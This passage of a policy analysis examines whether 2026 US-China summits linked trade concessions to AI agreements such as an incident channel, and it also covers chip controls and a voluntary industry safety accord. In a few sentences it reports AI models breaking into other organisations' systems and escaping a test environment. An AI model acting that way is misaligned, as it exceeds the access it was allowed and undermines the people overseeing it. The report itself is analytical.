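The choice of channel affects which bargains are possible. Officials who also control tariffs and purchases can offer changes to them in return for a concession on AI, which AI safety specialists cannot do. But Bessent and He do not run AI policy in their own countries, so neither can easily promise to change it.

The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no such connection to trade. The White House and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The Asia Society is more critical of the Americans, describing the whole channel as one of generalists without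 technical capacity or authority. The channel did not continue under President Trump.

### Washington in September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had already said he did not expect the summit to produce any guardrails.

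The White House published its list of results late on the last evening, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical passages on AI from both. The two governments would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese texts differed in two small ways. The White House put the next exchange "by November" and the State Council put it "in November". The American text also refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for all AI and does not mean AI that surpasses humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The State Council and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, used "AI" throughout.

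Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a model broke into a company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, each government could decide for itself whether to call the other.

The rest of the package was again commercial. China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each side would give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of the other's goods, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

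Trump played down the AI agreement almost at once. On 26 September he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He also said he and Xi had not talked about AI safety very much because he did not want to do anything about it, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. Beijing, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

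### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

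Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". According to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation.

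Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements and that these needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's appeal and found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

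Bessent made the most substantial claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

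### What the two governments agreed

| AI item | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Established, with the next exchange by November (White House, September) | Agreed, with the next exchange in November (State Council, September) |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed at Shenzhen (Bessent, on television) | Xi called for human control of AI in general, with no mention of military use |
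| Guardrails | Trump said in May that he and Xi had discussed "standard" ones | The foreign ministry spoke in May of "constructive discussions" and named no guardrails |

The first two items are well documented, because both governments published them in almost the same words, but they are agreements to talk and don't limit either country's AI. Only Bessent has reported the military item. Xi may well have agreed to it, since China has said similar things about human control for years, but it would be hard to hold anyone to an oral promise that only one side reports. Neither government has set out any guardrails.

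The AI dialogue probably did not meet in November. The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention a session, and Bessent did not describe one in his interview afterwards. When the Board of Trade first met, by video on 13 November, China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, as Ng reported. The AI dialogue got no similar announcement. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

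The same comparison is a reason to read the White House's wording cautiously. In September, the White House said the Board of Trade had begun operating that week, but the meeting that the Chinese ministry called the board's first took place about seven weeks later. A body that the White House says it has "established" may therefore not have met yet.

### Did the deals unblock anything?

These deals count as synergistic linkage only if someone who had been blocking an AI policy at home accepted it in return for something only the other country could supply. At Bonn in 1978, for example, Carter could present higher oil prices at home together with faster growth abroad.

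American farmers, meat exporters, coal producers and Boeing gained customers from the package, and importers could hope for lower tariffs on Chinese consumer goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. But opposition to AI rules had come mainly from the president, Republicans in Congress and parts of the technology industry, and sales of coal or soybeans give them no reason to accept mandatory testing.

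Three AI policies were also clearly stuck. Some legislators wanted the government to approve advanced models before release, others wanted a pause, and seventeen senators wanted a verifiable agreement with Xi. The 2026 deals include none of these. The senators' proposal came closest to what synergistic linkage would require, because it would have offered Chinese limits in exchange for American ones to conditional supporters like the 35 in the invented legislature. Trump ruled out that kind of bargain before the summit began.

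A more modest claim is that better trade relations made it politically safe for Trump to talk to Beijing about AI. This is plausible, but there was little resistance to overcome. The dialogue needed no vote in Congress, and Biden's administration had held one in 2024 without a trade package. Even Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who did not expect Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in good faith, recommended a narrow dialogue (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). If sceptics like him could accept talks, it is hard to argue that a trade package was needed to make them possible.

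The test is harder to apply to China, where disputes inside the government rarely become public. Chinese exporters gained from the tariff truce, which the leaders extended to 10 January 2027, and from the planned tariff cuts. No one has identified a Chinese AI rule that was stalled before the summits and advanced after them. After the May meeting, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that it mattered for a shared understanding of bottom lines and continued talks, not for immediate breakthroughs.

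In both countries, therefore, the AI items appear to have accompanied the trade deal without depending on it. There could still have been a private link, since it was government files that showed how Carter's advisers had tied oil to German growth, and the equivalent files for 2026 are still closed. But it would be odd for a president who had traded something for an AI agreement to tell reporters the next day that he would rather not cooperate.

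### Chips for safety

One bargain on AI could in principle pass Putnam's test. In May the Carnegie Endowment discussed what it called "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for Chinese cooperation on safety. Such a deal would benefit people who might otherwise resist limits on AI. American chip makers would gain a large market, and Chinese developers would gain computing power that their own government cannot yet provide. But the deal might lose support in Washington, because many people who fear Chinese AI want tighter controls.

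The Trump administration moved away from that bargain in November. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

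The rule is good evidence that Washington did not trade chips for safety in Shenzhen, because a government making that trade would have loosened its controls. The timing of the rule is weaker evidence, because officials probably need more than a few days to write one like this and may not have planned for it to coincide with the summit.

The combination of tighter controls and continued talks resembles McGuire's proposal for a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" on export controls. He thought only such pressure would change Beijing's calculations. In Putnam's terms, that would be reverberation, since China would accept limits to avoid a penalty. It is too early to judge whether this approach works. Xi was already calling for cooperation on AI safety in July, months before the new rule, and he made a similar appeal on the day it took effect. American officials had feared after Geneva that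 China would make AI talks conditional on getting chips, but Xi did not do so.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi left the White House, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

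1. Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, including a duty to keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

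The only evidence that the accord was America's side of a deal with China is that it followed the summit so closely. None of its four layers depends on what Chinese companies do, and Trump did not present it as matching a Chinese promise. On the day he signed it, he said he would never "stifle" a technology in which America was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

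Events inside the United States explain the accord much better. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The promise to stop models from hacking is an obvious response to these incidents. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had asked the industry to slow down, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest over safety.

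Voters were worried too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November and a backlash against data centres. A voluntary agreement let Trump show that he was acting. It did not require him to ask Congress for a law or offend an industry whose executives had given heavily to a political committee aligned with him.

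The domestic calls do not fully explain the accord's content, because several executives had asked for a slowdown and did not get one. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had rejected the idea in mid-September. His usual reason was that America must stay ahead of China, so competition with China may have helped to keep the accord weak. But Trump also disliked regulation in general. Rugaber and colleagues noted that Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who both signed, had downplayed the danger of runaway AI, so an accord that all six companies would sign was unlikely to include a slowdown.

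The same incidents probably did more to advance the incident channel than any Chinese argument. American officials had raised the idea in May, before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July. By September the officials had a concrete reason to want a channel, and they were the ones who brought a proposal to New York.

### Quoting each other at home

On 24 September, as the summit began, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). He cited China's position to argue against new guardrails, which is the clearest case of either leader using the other's position at home.

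Trump's account of Xi's views was very selective. In July Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards on AI, and at the summit he spoke of human control. Trump may have been right in a narrower sense, since nothing the two governments published shows that Beijing asked for binding limits on either country. Two days later Trump said that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress at a time when "we're leading China by a lot". He had cited China first as a government that agreed with him and then as a rival that America had to beat, and he reached the same conclusion both times.

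Xi does not appear to have quoted Trump on AI, but the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting recorded Trump's interest in cooperating on "super intelligence". It used that term only for Trump's remarks and used "AI" for Xi's, even though the White House had said that both leaders would use the new name. If the Americans hoped to change how Beijing talks about the technology, they had not succeeded by November.

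The disagreement over global rules was a smaller obstacle to bilateral talks than it sounded. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had said after the Washington summit that America was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. This position left room for the incident channel but ruled out anything like a multilateral treaty. Xi's call for coordination was more welcoming, but he did not offer to limit any Chinese model, so neither leader had to defend a concession at home.

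### Who would run the dialogue?

Even if both leaders wanted more, their governments might struggle to deliver it. The Asia Society argues that in each country, the officials who understand frontier models lack the authority to make binding decisions about them, and the officials with that authority do not know how to test a model.

In the United States, most of the expertise is at CAISI, the government's testing centre, which cannot stop a model's release. It has also been politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more power, but neither was set up to study how models behave. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small.

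China similarly divides control of AI among the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the security ministries and the army. He Lifeng can negotiate about trade, but other senior leaders oversee technology and the internet. The foreign ministry can agree to principles but cannot direct the bodies that would apply them. The association that Andrew Yao and Xue Lan helped to found is China's counterpart to CAISI, but it is a network whose members do some testing, so an American official would not know exactly whom to call about a dangerous model.

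The same analysis suggests that talks might start with weapons of mass destruction, because neither government wants AI to help terrorists get them. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and China's safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among its concerns. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of hacking its networks.

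This argument, made in June, was that bureaucratic weakness was a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. Trump's September remarks suggest that a lack of will matters at least as much. Lack of will and bureaucratic weakness also reinforce each other. A president who does not want guardrails has little reason to build up a testing office for talks about them, and without such an office negotiators have little to discuss.

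The Asia Society suggests watching whether Beijing's team includes Zeng Yi, the scientist who briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction. The American equivalent would be staff from CAISI. If only trade officials attend, the AI dialogue will probably remain a short item at the end of talks about tariffs, as it was in New York.
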